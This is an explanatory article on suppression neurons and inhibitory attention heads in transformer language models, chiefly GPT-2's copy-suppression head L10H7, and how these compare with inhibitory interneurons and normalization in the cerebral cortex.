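# Suppression neurons and inhibitory heads in language models compared with cortical inhibition

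## Excitation, inhibition and the parts of a language model

A language model predicts text one piece at a time by assigning a probability to every piece that could come next, given the words so far. It builds this prediction up in layers, with many thousands of small components each contributing a little. Some of these components mostly lower the scores of particular words, often words that earlier layers had begun to predict. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability (the field that tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs) use names such as suppression neurons, negative heads and inhibition heads for these components.

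The terms "suppression neuron" and "inhibitory head" suggest a comparison with the brain. The cerebral cortex, the brain's outer sheet, contains inhibitory cells, which make other cells less likely to fire. Whether a part of a language model does something similar when it lowers a word's score depends on how both systems work and on what "suppress" and "similar" mean. "Suppress" can refer to at least four different operations, and "similar" to at least three kinds of resemblance.

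### How a transformer scores the next word

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Most detailed studies of suppression have used GPT-2, a family of transformers that OpenAI released in 2019. These models are tiny by present standards, but their successors have the same basic parts.

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 of them in GPT-2). It turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, and then passes that vector through its layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture of this process that researchers still use. At each token position there is a running vector, the residual stream. Every component "reads" from the stream, which means that it multiplies the vector by learned weights, and "writes" to it,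 which means that it adds a vector of its own. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives the rule in one line:

$$r_t^{(\ell+1)} = r_t^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}$$

Here $r_t^{(\ell)}$ is the stream at token position $t$ as it enters layer $\ell$, and the other two terms are what that layer's attention heads and feed-forward neurons add.

The residual stream is a sum, so whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer adds its negative. If an early layer writes a bad guess into the stream, a later component can only subtract it or outweigh it. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such subtraction in neurons whose output weights pointed almost opposite to their input weights, as if they detected a vector and wrote its negative. They speculated that these neurons might be freeing up space in the stream.

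At the last layer the model compares the stream with one stored vector per token, $u_v$ for token $v$. This step is the unembedding, and the result $z_v = u_v \cdot r$ is the token's logit, its score. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary, so each token's probability depends on every token's logit. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only three words, and after the phrase "All's fair in love and" it gives "love" 60%, "war" 20% and "hate" 20%. If some component lowers the logit of "love" by 2, the probability of "love" falls to about 17%, and "war" and "hate" rise to about 42% each, though their logits haven't changed. Subtracting 2 from all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^{-2}$ cancels. Lowering a word's logit therefore suppresses the word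 only if its logit falls relative to those of other words, which somewhat complicates the comparison with the cortex below.

Attention heads are the parts that move information between token positions. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes it, a head reads from the streams at the current and earlier positions and writes the result into the stream at the current one. Leaving out a scale factor, the output of a head at position $i$ is

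$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j\right)$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ and the $W$ matrices are learned. The formula splits into two halves. The QK circuit ($W_Q^T W_K$, for query and key) determines how much weight $A_{ij}$ the head places on each earlier token. The OV circuit ($W_O W_V$, for output and value) determines what the head writes once it has placed the weight.

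The sign of a head's effect comes from its OV circuit, because attention weights come out of a softmax and are never negative. To find out whether attending to a token raises or lowers the logits of other tokens, researchers multiply the OV circuit by the embedding and unembedding matrices. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) writes the product as $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, where $W_E$ is the matrix of token embeddings and $W_U$ is the unembedding. Each column of the product lists how attending to one token changes the logit of every token, and the diagonal holds the effect of attending to a token on its own logit. A head with a positive diagonal is a copying head. Elhage and colleagues judged 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer toy model to be copying heads, using a summary statistic closely related to the diagonal. A head with a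 negative diagonal lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to.

Feed-forward neurons work on one position at a time. For GPT-2, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write a whole layer of them as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x + b_{in}) + b_{out}$$

Each neuron $j$ has one vector of input weights and one of output weights. The input weights determine which streams activate it. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ leaves large positive values nearly unchanged and maps negative ones to about zero. The neuron then adds its output vector to the stream in proportion to its activation. Its effect on the logit of token $v$ is the activation times $u_v \cdot w_{out}^j$. Each neuron has about 50,000 such products, typically some positive and some negative, so it can raise the logits of some tokens and lower those of others at once.

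### Reading and removing the parts

Researchers mainly use three tools to find out what a component does to a prediction.

The logit lens applies the final unembedding to the stream at an earlier layer, such as layer 5 or layer 9. It computes $u_v \cdot r^{(\ell)}$ for every token and ranks the tokens by the result, which gives a rough record of how the model's prediction develops. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) used it to find that GPT-2 Small was about to repeat "love" in the phrase above before a late head pushed the word down. A word missing from the readout may still be present in the stream, because early layers may hold information in a form that the final unembedding does not match. In some models, the readout from early layers is close to nonsense.

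A component's direct effect is the change it makes to the logits through its own addition to the residual stream. The final stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs $o_c$ of all components $c$, so each logit is also a sum, to which component $c$ contributes $u_v \cdot o_c$ for token $v$, where $u_v$ is the token's unembedding vector. The model rescales the stream just before the unembedding, a step called layer normalization, and researchers usually hold the scale fixed when they compute this sum. The direct effect excludes changes that a component causes through later components. For example, a head may barely change the logits directly but still redirect the attention of five later heads.

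Mean ablation is an intervention in which the researcher replaces a component's output with its average over many inputs, runs the rest of the model as usual, and records the change in the final prediction. Researchers use the average instead of zero because later layers were trained alongside the component and may rely on its typical output, much as they would on a constant. Using zero would remove that typical output too, which would mix the effect of losing it with the effect of losing the component's response to the particular text. If a head lowers the score of "love" by 0.1 on a typical text and by 2 on this one, mean ablation isolates the 1.9 that is specific to this text. Researchers can also ablate only some of the paths leading out of a component to separate its direct effect from the rest.

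Ablation can understate a component's importance, a known weakness that particularly affects suppressing components. McDougall and colleagues warn that other components may change their behaviour after the removal and partly compensate for it. They add that methods built to find components that help with a task can miss those that suppress the answer.

### Inhibition in the cortex

Cortical neurons fall into two main classes. Pyramidal cells release the transmitter glutamate, which makes the receiving cell more likely to fire. Interneurons release GABA (gamma-aminobutyric acid), which normally makes it less likely to fire. According to *Id2 GABAergic interneurons comprise a neglected fourth major group*, pyramidal cells send axons both nearby and to distant areas, whereas interneurons typically act on nearby pyramidal cells and other interneurons. The review *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis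 and Diaschisis* reports that about 80% of neurons in human cortex are excitatory and 20% inhibitory, and that almost all long-range connections are excitatory. A pyramidal cell receives thousands of excitatory and inhibitory inputs and fires when excitation exceeds inhibition by enough.

Neuroscientists describe what a sensory cell responds to by its receptive field. In visual cortex, this is the small patch of the visual field where a stimulus can make the cell fire. A stimulus outside the patch does not make the cell fire by itself, but it can change the cell's response to a stimulus inside, and inhibition is one possible cause.

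Dale's principle, named after the physiologist Henry Dale, is the rule that matters most for the comparison. It began as a claim about chemistry, roughly that a neuron releases the same transmitters at all its synapses. Modellers use a stronger version, in which a cell either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way of building this into an artificial network, which is to write the matrix of connections as $W = QD$, where $Q$ has no negative entries and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of plus and minus ones, so that all of a unit's outgoing connections have the same sign.

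The one-sign rule describes most cortical cells well, but it has exceptions. In *Paradoxical network excitation by glutamate release from VGluT3+ GABAergic interneurons*, Pelkey, Calvigioni and colleagues (2020) recorded from connected pairs of cells in the mouse hippocampus and found interneurons that release both GABA and glutamate onto the same targets. Inhibition normally dominated, but excitation took over when the researchers interfered with the enzyme that makes GABA.

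Ordinary artificial networks do not follow Dale's principle, under which each neuron is either excitatory or inhibitory. Starting them with units whose outgoing weights all share one sign does not help because, as Wang and colleagues note, unconstrained training flips the signs of individual weights. However, a network can work well without mixing signs within a unit. Their constrained network, in which training can switch a whole unit from excitatory to inhibitory, matched an unconstrained one on a set of 20 cognitive tasks.

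It is hard to define excitatory and inhibitory neurons in a transformer because the signs of a neuron's raw output weights have no meaning by themselves. Rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, can change those signs without changing the model's behaviour. The signs have meaning only relative to a target, such as the logit of a word or the input weights of a later neuron. Even when the targets are logits, the absolute sign is arbitrary, because softmax gives the same probabilities if the same constant is added to every logit. A large enough constant could therefore make a neuron's effects on all the words positive or all of them negative. Calling a neuron inhibitory because of its effects on the logits requires a baseline, commonly the average over the vocabulary, whereas calling a GABA synapse inhibitory does not.

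### Four operations under one name

In its simplest sense, "suppression" means subtracting from an output. A component writes a vector that lowers the logits of certain tokens, and it can do this without changing the rest of the model. For example, Gurnee and colleagues show a neuron in a GPT-2 model that lowers the probability of the whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which mostly occur in text as years.

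Blocking, by contrast, targets another component. The same study found neurons that increase a head's attention to the first token of the text. A head that attends to this token writes very little, so these neurons in effect switch the head off. How this changes the logits depends on what the head would have written, so blocking a head that lowers a word's logit raises that logit.

A third operation is scaling, in which a whole population shrinks together. Eyono, Levenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits*, put subtraction and scaling into one equation for the input to a layer of excitatory units:

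$$z = \frac{W^{EE}h^{E} - W^{EI}h^{I}}{\sqrt{U^{EI}h^{D}}}$$

The excitation $h^E$ comes from the previous layer. One group of inhibitory units, $h^I$, subtracts from it, and another group, $h^D$, divides the result. The $W$ and $U$ terms are connection weights. In the three-word example, subtracting 2 from the logit of "love" moved it from first place to last. Dividing all three logits by 2 instead keeps "love" first but makes the prediction less certain, with about 46% for "love" and 27% for each of the others. Gurnee and colleagues found a few neurons in GPT-2 that change the certainty of its predictions in roughly this way, by acting on the final layer normalization.

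People also use "inhibition" to describe behaviour, as when a person holds back a remark or a model instructed to avoid a word does not produce it. This behaviour is weak evidence about the mechanism. A model can avoid a word because something lowered its logit, because something else raised the logits of the alternatives, or because no part of the model ever predicted it. A component can also strongly suppress a word by subtracting from its logit, cutting its probability from 90% to 60%, and the model will most likely still produce the word.

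### Computation, circuit and purpose

Likeness also needs to be defined. Gurnee and colleagues faced a related problem when they asked whether separately trained models learn "the same" neurons, and they borrowed the vision scientist David Marr's idea that a system can be described at several levels. Two networks may agree in their input-output behaviour, the steps they take, the information they hold, or their individual parts, usually only to some degree. Three levels are enough to compare language models with cortex.

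Two systems share a computation if the same rule maps inputs to outputs in both, for instance if both divide each response by the summed activity of a group. They share a circuit if similar parts, connected in a similar way, carry out the rule. They share a purpose if the rule solves the same problem in both. An equation that fits both systems supports a shared computation, but showing a shared circuit requires tracing connections, and showing a shared purpose requires knowing something about what goes wrong without the part, or why training or evolution favoured it.

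*Interneuronal modulations as a functional switch for cortical computations* divides the classical purposes of cortical inhibition into those that keep the network stable and rhythmic and those that refine what the cortex represents. Drugs that block GABA transmission cause seizures, which is strong evidence for the first group. A transformer has no obvious counterpart to this instability, because activity passes through its layers only once per prediction, so there is no recurrent excitation to grow out of control. Refinement is a more promising candidate for a shared purpose.

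Eyono and colleagues trained networks that obey Dale's principle to classify pictures of clothing under changing brightness. Adding layer normalization as a fixed formula improved learning, and the researchers could then delete the inhibitory units before training without a significant loss of accuracy. The network still performed the normalization, but without an inhibitory circuit. Next, they removed the formula and trained inhibitory units to normalize activity by subtraction and division. The units brought the average and spread of the activity close to their targets, but the networks still learned less well than those with the formula. The formula had also normalized the error signals that adjust the weights during training, and the inhibitory units had not. When the researchers normalized those signals too, accuracy matched that of the networks with the formula. Subtracting the average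 error from each signal accounted for most of the gain.

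## Attention heads that lower words already in the text

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", and GPT-2 Small nearly always gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". Yet two of the model's 144 attention heads lower the logit of "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found these heads while tracing how the model completes such sentences. They measured the heads' effect but could only guess why a trained model would contain heads that lower the logit of the right answer.

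### Two heads that lower the right name

Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates and filled in names, places and objects at random. Each sentence mentions one name twice and another once, and the right answer is the name mentioned once. To score the model, they subtracted the logit of the repeated name from the logit of the right one. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences and was positive in 99.3% of them.

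To find the heads responsible, the researchers used a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on a sentence about Mary and John, and again on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. Then they repeated the first run, but replaced what a single head sent directly to the logits with what that head had sent in the second run. The other heads kept their original outputs. If the head had been helping, the lead of "Mary" over "John" should shrink.

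The lead shrank most for three heads in layers 9 and 10, which the researchers called name movers. These heads attend mostly to "Mary" (with an average weight of 0.59) and copy it to the output. The lead grew for two others, head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7) and head 10 in layer 11 (L11H10), with layers and heads numbered from zero. These two attend to names much as the name movers do but write to the output with the opposite sign.

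Wang and colleagues used the model's weights to check whether two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, lower the names they attend to. They multiplied the model's internal vector for a name by a head's OV circuit and then by the unembedding, and looked for the same name among the top five tokens. For the name-mover heads, it appeared there more than 95% of the time. For L10H7 and L11H10, it appeared 98% of the time after the researchers flipped the sign of the OV circuit, compared with 12% for an average head. They called these two heads negative name-mover heads and speculated that such heads let the model hedge its predictions.

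That name is easy to misread. L10H7 lowers "Mary", but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes it as a "subject suppressor", which would mean that it lowers "John". Lowering "John" would help with the task, and a separate group, the S-inhibition heads, has a similar effect by steering the name movers' attention away from "John".

### The same behaviour on random tokens

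The negative name movers, the two heads that lower the correct name in one family of sentences, also lower the correct token in repeated random text, which suggests that their behavior is not a quirk of those sentences. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. Every token in the second half is predictable, because it follows the same token as it did the first time. In that half, most of the name movers raised the logit of the correct next token, and the negative name movers lowered it.

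Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, had already observed this pattern in larger models. They studied induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head attends to B and raises its logit. They tested for such heads on repeated random tokens using two scores. The prefix-matching score measures how much a head attends to the B that followed the earlier A, and the copying score measures whether the head raises the logit of the token it attends to.

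Olsson and colleagues tested heads for prefix matching and copying in a series of Anthropic models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The models with more than 16 layers contained a few heads that scored well on prefix matching but below zero on copying. Such a head finds where the sequence occurred before and lowers the logit of the token that came next. Olsson and colleagues listed these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads among their unexplained curiosities. The heads are now more often called anti-induction heads, a name from McDougall and colleagues.

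### Copy suppression

In 2023, McDougall and colleagues argued that negative name movers and anti-induction heads are the same kind of head, identified by two different tests. They studied L10H7 on OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data, and found that its main function was what they call copy suppression.

Copy suppression has three steps. In "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers first predict "love", a word already in the text. L10H7 then attends from "and" back to the earlier "love". Finally, it writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which raises the probability of "war". The same thing happens in other text. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the earlier layers predict a second "Adobe" where the real text has "passwords". In another passage, they predict "cocaine and cocaine" where the text has "cocaine and alcohol".

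The same three steps that lower "love" explain why L10H7 lowers "Mary". The name movers copy "Mary" to the output, so by layer 10 the model is predicting a word that is already in the text, and L10H7 lowers it. None of the steps depends on whether the prediction is right, so the head looks harmful in the name task, where the predicted repeat is almost always right, and useful in "All's fair in love and", where it is wrong.

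If this account is correct, the negative heads should attend to "Mary" because the name movers predict it. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the name movers' input to the negative heads with activity from sentences about unrelated names. Afterwards, L10H7 attended to "Mary" only 0.08 more than to "John", and L11H10 attended to the two names almost equally.

A pruning study provides a less direct test of copy suppression. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) deleted 30% of GPT-2's feed-forward neurons, chosen by the size of their weights, and left every attention head in place. In the damaged model, two of the name movers attended mainly to "John", and accuracy on the name task fell from 94.8% to 17.7%. The contribution of the negative name movers also changed sign. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call these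 heads a "self-correcting brake" and interpret the change as a loss of function. Copy suppression is another possible explanation. If the name movers now copy "John", the negative heads should lower "John", which helps "Mary". But the reversed contribution was less than a quarter of its original size, so this explanation is a conjecture.

Anti-induction has a similar explanation. In the second half of a repeated sequence, induction heads predict B. Since B is already in the text, a copy-suppressing head attends to it and lowers it. That head would get a high prefix-matching score even though only the induction heads matched the prefix. McDougall and colleagues found supporting evidence when they compared heads across several models, including GPT-2 and EleutherAI's openly released Pythia models. Among heads that showed both behaviours, those that lowered the right name more strongly also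 tended to lower the next random token more strongly. In GPT-2 Small, L10H7 ranked first on both measures. This correlation doesn't show that the heads Olsson and colleagues found in their largest models go through the same three steps.

To see how often the steps occur in ordinary text, McDougall and colleagues looked at the 5% of positions where L10H7 had the greatest effect. These positions account for half of the head's benefit to the model, measured by loss, the penalty a model incurs for giving the actual next token a low probability. A sampled case counted as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

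- A token already in the text was among the model's ten leading predictions just before L10H7, as measured with the logit lens.
- That token was one of the two to which the head attended most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

Eighty per cent of the sampled cases met all three conditions. Each condition is somewhat loose, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one token would very rarely meet all three by chance. The sample includes only the positions where the head matters most, so the figure isn't an estimate for text in general.

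### What the head writes

The evidence so far comes from running the model. McDougall and colleagues also looked for copy suppression in the weights of L10H7, which should show what the head would do with any token, including tokens that rarely come up in a sample. For the OV circuit they computed

$$M_{OV} = W_U\, W_O W_V\, E$$

This is the product from the previous section, except that $E$ replaces the raw token embeddings $W_E$ with the output of the first feed-forward layer when run on each token alone. Later parts of GPT-2 Small seem to identify tokens mostly by this output. Subtracting the raw embedding from the stream after the first layer slightly lowered the model's average loss, from 3.047 to 3.044.

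The diagonal again holds each token's effect on its own logit. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column, so when L10H7 attends to one of these tokens, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For 98.86% of tokens, the entry is in the lowest 5% of the column. L10H7 therefore lowers the logit of almost any token it attends to, not only names.

These calculations treat single tokens in isolation, but a real residual stream carries much more information. McDougall and colleagues therefore collected cases from OpenWebText in which L10H7 gave an earlier token more than 10% of its attention. The attended token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of these cases, slightly below the figure calculated from the weights.

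Many of the tokens that L10H7 fails to suppress are function words such as "of", "that", "their" and "the", which writers repeat often. In 42% of the cases from real text, the attended token was among the ten lowered most, but another token fell further. About 90% of the time, the two tokens were linked by a plural, a change of capitals, a shared root or something similar. For example, in a passage about "private prisons", the head attended to "prisons" but lowered "prison" most. McDougall and colleagues suggest that the head suppresses a small family of related words, including the attended word.

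### When the head attends

The QK circuit has to account for the second step, in which the head picks out the word that the model is about to repeat. The corresponding matrix is

$$M_{QK} = W_U\, W_Q^T W_K\, E$$

The matrix has a row for each predicted token and a column for each token in the text. The entry in row $p$ and column $s$ is the raw attention score that L10H7 gives to an earlier token $s$ when the residual stream at the current position contains only the unembedding vector of $p$, which represents a prediction of $p$. If the head attends most strongly to the predicted token, the largest entry in each row should be on the diagonal, and this is true for 95.72% of tokens.

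The evidence favours a match between a predicted word and an earlier word over a match between two occurrences of a word. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the vector for predicting "love" is also the vector for reading "love". The head might therefore just attend to earlier tokens that resemble the current one, as some heads do. McDougall and colleagues tested this by putting the effective embedding $E$ on both sides, so that the row stood for the current token instead of the predicted token. The diagonal stood out much less. L3H0, a head that detects repeated tokens, showed the reverse pattern, with better matches when the row stood for the current token.

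### An invented example

Suppose the text so far is "All's fair in love and", and the layers before L10H7 have narrowed the next word to three candidates, with invented logits of 5 for "love", 4.5 for "war" and 3 for "peace". The softmax turns these into probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%.

"Love" is the leading prediction and it's in the text, so the QK circuit gives it a high score and the head places 0.8 of its attention there. At full attention, the OV circuit would change the logit of "love" by −2. The new logit is

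$$5 + 0.8 \times (-2) = 3.4$$

The other two logits do not change. The probabilities become 21% for "love", 64% for "war" and 14% for "peace", so "war" is now the most likely of the three.

Now suppose the earlier layers had given "love" a logit of only 2. The word would match the prediction poorly, so the head might give it 0.1 of its attention and lower its logit by just 0.2, which would reduce its probability from about 6% to 5%. The amount L10H7 subtracts therefore depends on how strongly the model was predicting the word. A cortical counterpart would have to be inhibitory and show the same dependence.

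The example also shows that a head can reduce the average loss even if it sometimes lowers the right answer. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. With the first set of numbers, the head reduces the loss by 0.61 if the next word is "war" or "peace" and increases it by 0.99 if the next word is "love", so it helps on average if "love" comes next less than about 38% of the time. In the name task the repeat comes next every time, so the head always increases the loss, although never by enough to change the model's usual choice.

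### What the 76.9% measures

A head could pass all these tests even if most of its effect came from something other than copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues therefore removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect remained. They focused on the direct effect because most of the head's influence on the loss comes from its direct contribution to the logits.

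The researchers cut down the head's weighted sum over earlier tokens in two steps. On the QK side, they kept only the vectors from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at the current position, and replaced the others with averages. On the OV side, they kept only the part of each vector that pointed along the unembedding vector of the token it came from, and dropped that part if it raised the token's logit. In "All's fair in love and", the first step keeps the vector from "love", and the second keeps only the part of it that lowers the logit for "love".

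They then compared the model's output probabilities $\pi$ with the probabilities $\pi'$ that it gave with the reduced head. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_v \pi_v \log \frac{\pi_v}{\pi'_v}$$

The share of the effect that copy suppression explains is

$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{mean ablation}}}$$

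where the bars are averages over OpenWebText and the denominator comes from mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect. The result was 76.9%. If losing the direct effect moved the model's output by 0.100 on this measure, keeping only copy suppression would leave the output 0.023 from where it started. The figure is therefore not the proportion of words on which L10H7 performs copy suppression, and it leaves out anything the head does through later components.

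The QK cut alone preserved 95.2% of the effect, and the OV cut alone preserved 81.1%. So L10H7 does very little by attending to words that the model isn't predicting, and most of what copy suppression fails to explain is in what the head writes. Related words probably account for some of it, since the OV cut stops the head from also lowering "prison" when it attends to "prisons". Copy suppression worked best as an explanation in the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the output most, where it explained 88.1% of the effect.

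By other measures, copy suppression preserved 82% of the head's average benefit to the loss, but only 45% of the effect when McDougall and colleagues counted the size of each change in loss and ignored its direction. One reason the figures differ is that the head also shifts the logits of very unlikely words. When such a word turns out to be the next one, the shift changes the loss considerably but barely affects the divergence. In the same analysis, L10H7 made the prediction worse almost as often as it made it better, though this was true of most heads in the last three layers.

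A more serious qualification is that when the researchers applied similar cuts to all the heads in layers 9 to 11, many kept more than 50% of their effect. L10H7 had the highest score, so the measure does distinguish it. But a head with a quite different function can evidently score above 50%, which makes 76.9% less impressive than it would be if the baseline were zero.

### The part of the query that nobody has explained

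The weakest part of the account is how L10H7 recognises a prediction. The 95.72% figure comes from an artificial query containing only one unembedding vector. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the head's attention in real text from the unembedding directions alone, they preserved only 25% of its effect, even though they left the OV circuit intact. The 95.2% from the QK cut is consistent with this result because that cut used the head's real attention weights and only discarded some tokens.

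McDougall and colleagues raised the figure from 25% to 61% by letting related words count towards a match and fitting a scale and an offset for each token in the vocabulary. In 39 of the 57 worst remaining failures, L10H7 was attending most to a capitalised word. They take this to mean that their simplified query missed some instances of copy suppression, and that the head wasn't doing a different job in those cases.

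In the name task, the name movers supply both the prediction of "Mary" and the other signal that L10H7 uses to choose a word. McDougall and colleagues split each name mover's output into a part along the unembedding vector of "Mary" and a part at right angles to it. Adding more of the first part to L10H7's query increased its attention to "Mary", which fits the theory. But the second part contributed slightly more to the head's preference for "Mary" over "John". The researchers don't know what this part represents, so how the head chooses a word is much less well understood than what it does with the word. The name movers may also be sending a signal that marks the word they have copied.

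### Larger and newer models

McDougall and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis in GPT-2 Medium and Pythia. In GPT-2 Medium, the QK test singled out two of the three heads that most strongly lowered the right name. In Pythia, they found weaker signs of copy suppression. Pythia has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so copy suppression can't depend entirely on GPT-2's shared matrix. The evidence for both models is much more limited than for L10H7, and McDougall and colleagues say they lack a mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in models other than GPT-2 Small.

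In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) describe a related kind of head in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. At the end of training, some heads lower the repeated name, "John", in the name task. This suppression helps with the task, so these heads aren't negative name movers. Dahiya and Blondin selected heads for lowering "John", so their result doesn't show how many other Pythia heads lower "Mary".

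A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that repeats the full L10H7 analysis, including both weight matrices and the ablation, in a larger model. The studies it found support parts of the account or use the term more loosely.

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) uses the term "copy suppression" more loosely. In its tiny transformers, trained to sort lists of numbers, a copying head and a suppressing head attend to the same tokens. The two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head can't respond to what the copying head has written. It makes small adjustments to the copying head's output but, unlike L10H7, doesn't detect an earlier prediction.

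In *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (2025), Campregher et al. studied how models respond when a text contradicts a fact they have learned. Some heads favour the learned fact over the claim in the text, but strengthening these heads can also inhibit correct facts. The paper therefore concludes that the heads suppress copying in general rather than detect falsehoods, which fits the finding that L10H7 lowers "Mary" and "love" alike. Campregher et al. also found that heads in larger models were more specialised and more sensitive to the category of fact. If that holds for copy suppression more widely, a large model may have no single head that lowers nearly every word in its vocabulary, as L10H7 does.

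The closest evidence from a larger model concerns questions with several right answers, such as a request for cities in a given country, where the model has to avoid repeating cities it has already listed. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examined this in models including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. The researchers compared the output of the feed-forward layers with and without blocking attention from the last token to the earlier answers. Attention to the earlier answers led the feed-forward layers to lower the logits of those answers and raise the logits of new ones. Most attention heads contributed moderately to both promotion and suppression, so suppression in these models is spread over many heads as well as the feed-forward layers.

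## Neurons that lower groups of words

When Llama-3-8B-Instruct lists cities, its feed-forward layers help to lower the names it has already given. The neurons in these layers are in one respect easier to study than a head like L10H7, which lowers whichever word it attends to and so has different targets in different texts. A neuron always writes along the same output vector, so if that vector lowers open parentheses in a recipe, it also lowers them in a court judgment. Researchers can therefore work out a neuron's targets from the weights without running the model.

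Researchers have defined suppressing neurons either by which words a neuron's output lowers or by whether the output opposes what the neuron detected. The two definitions pick out very different sets of neurons.

### Finding the targets in the weights

Gurnee and colleagues studied five GPT-2 Medium models trained on the same data from different random initial weights. They computed each neuron's direct effect on the logit of every token $v$ per unit of activation, $e_v = u_v \cdot w_{out}$, from the weights alone. In GPT-2 a strongly active neuron always has a positive activation, so a negative $e_v$ means the neuron lowers the logit of $v$ when it fires.

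GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 neurons and therefore nearly five billion of these numbers, far too many to inspect by eye. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked at the shape of each neuron's list. With $m$ for the mean of the effects, $s$ for their standard deviation and $V$ for the number of tokens, the two main statistics are

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_v \left(\frac{e_v - m}{s}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_v \left(\frac{e_v - m}{s}\right)^4$$

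Kurtosis is high when a few tokens lie very far from the rest, and the sign of the skew shows which side they are on. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3 and a skew of 0.

Suppose a neuron lowers 500 of 50,000 tokens by 1 and leaves the others alone. Its effects have a kurtosis of about 98 and a skew of about −9.8. High kurtosis with negative skew identifies a suppression neuron. If the neuron raised the same 500 tokens by 1, the kurtosis would be the same but the skew would be about +9.8, which identifies a prediction neuron. A partition neuron raises one part of the vocabulary and lowers the other. If it raised half the tokens by 1 and lowered the other half by 1, its kurtosis would be only 1 and its skew 0, but the variance of its effects would be about 100 times that of the suppression neuron, so high variance identifies it.

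Both formulas subtract the mean first, which solves the baseline problem that softmax creates. A neuron that lowered the logits of 49,500 tokens by 1 and left the other 500 unchanged would correctly count as a prediction neuron, because softmax gives the same probabilities as if the neuron had raised those 500 by 1.

However, a neuron that lowered 500 unrelated tokens would have the same kurtosis and skew as one that lowered 500 year tokens. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran several hundred automated tests for properties the affected tokens might share, such as being in capitals or containing a digit. One suppression neuron in GPT-2 Medium lowers tokens that contain an open parenthesis. A partition neuron raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't, so it roughly favours starting a new word over continuing the current one. Some neurons raise the year tokens from 1700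 to 2050, and others lower them.

These clear examples come from a small minority of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues concentrated on neurons with a close counterpart in the other four copies, meaning one that was active on much the same text. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons met their threshold, and in the later layers almost all of these were prediction, suppression or partition neurons.

### Suppression at the very end

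The same statistics, computed for every neuron, show where each type lies in the model. Prediction neurons become increasingly common from about the halfway point, and then the mix shifts suddenly towards suppression neurons in the last few layers. The pattern was nearly identical in all five copies of GPT-2 Medium. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which might have caused the pattern, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The results were largely the same.

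Geva and colleagues proposed in 2022 that feed-forward layers build predictions by promoting words. Gurnee and colleagues amended this account because late layers also suppress words. They suggested that the model first makes positive predictions and then sharpens or calibrates them at the end.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad et al., 2024) places this order within a larger account of four "stages of inference". Early layers assemble tokens into words and phrases. The next layers build up features of the things the text mentions, a stage called feature engineering. In the second half, many components together push up candidate next tokens, and the final layers then remove what no longer belongs in the prediction, a stage called residual sharpening. These stages are typical of each depth, but they overlap. The heads L10H7 and L11H10 also fit this account, since they are in the last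 two of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers.

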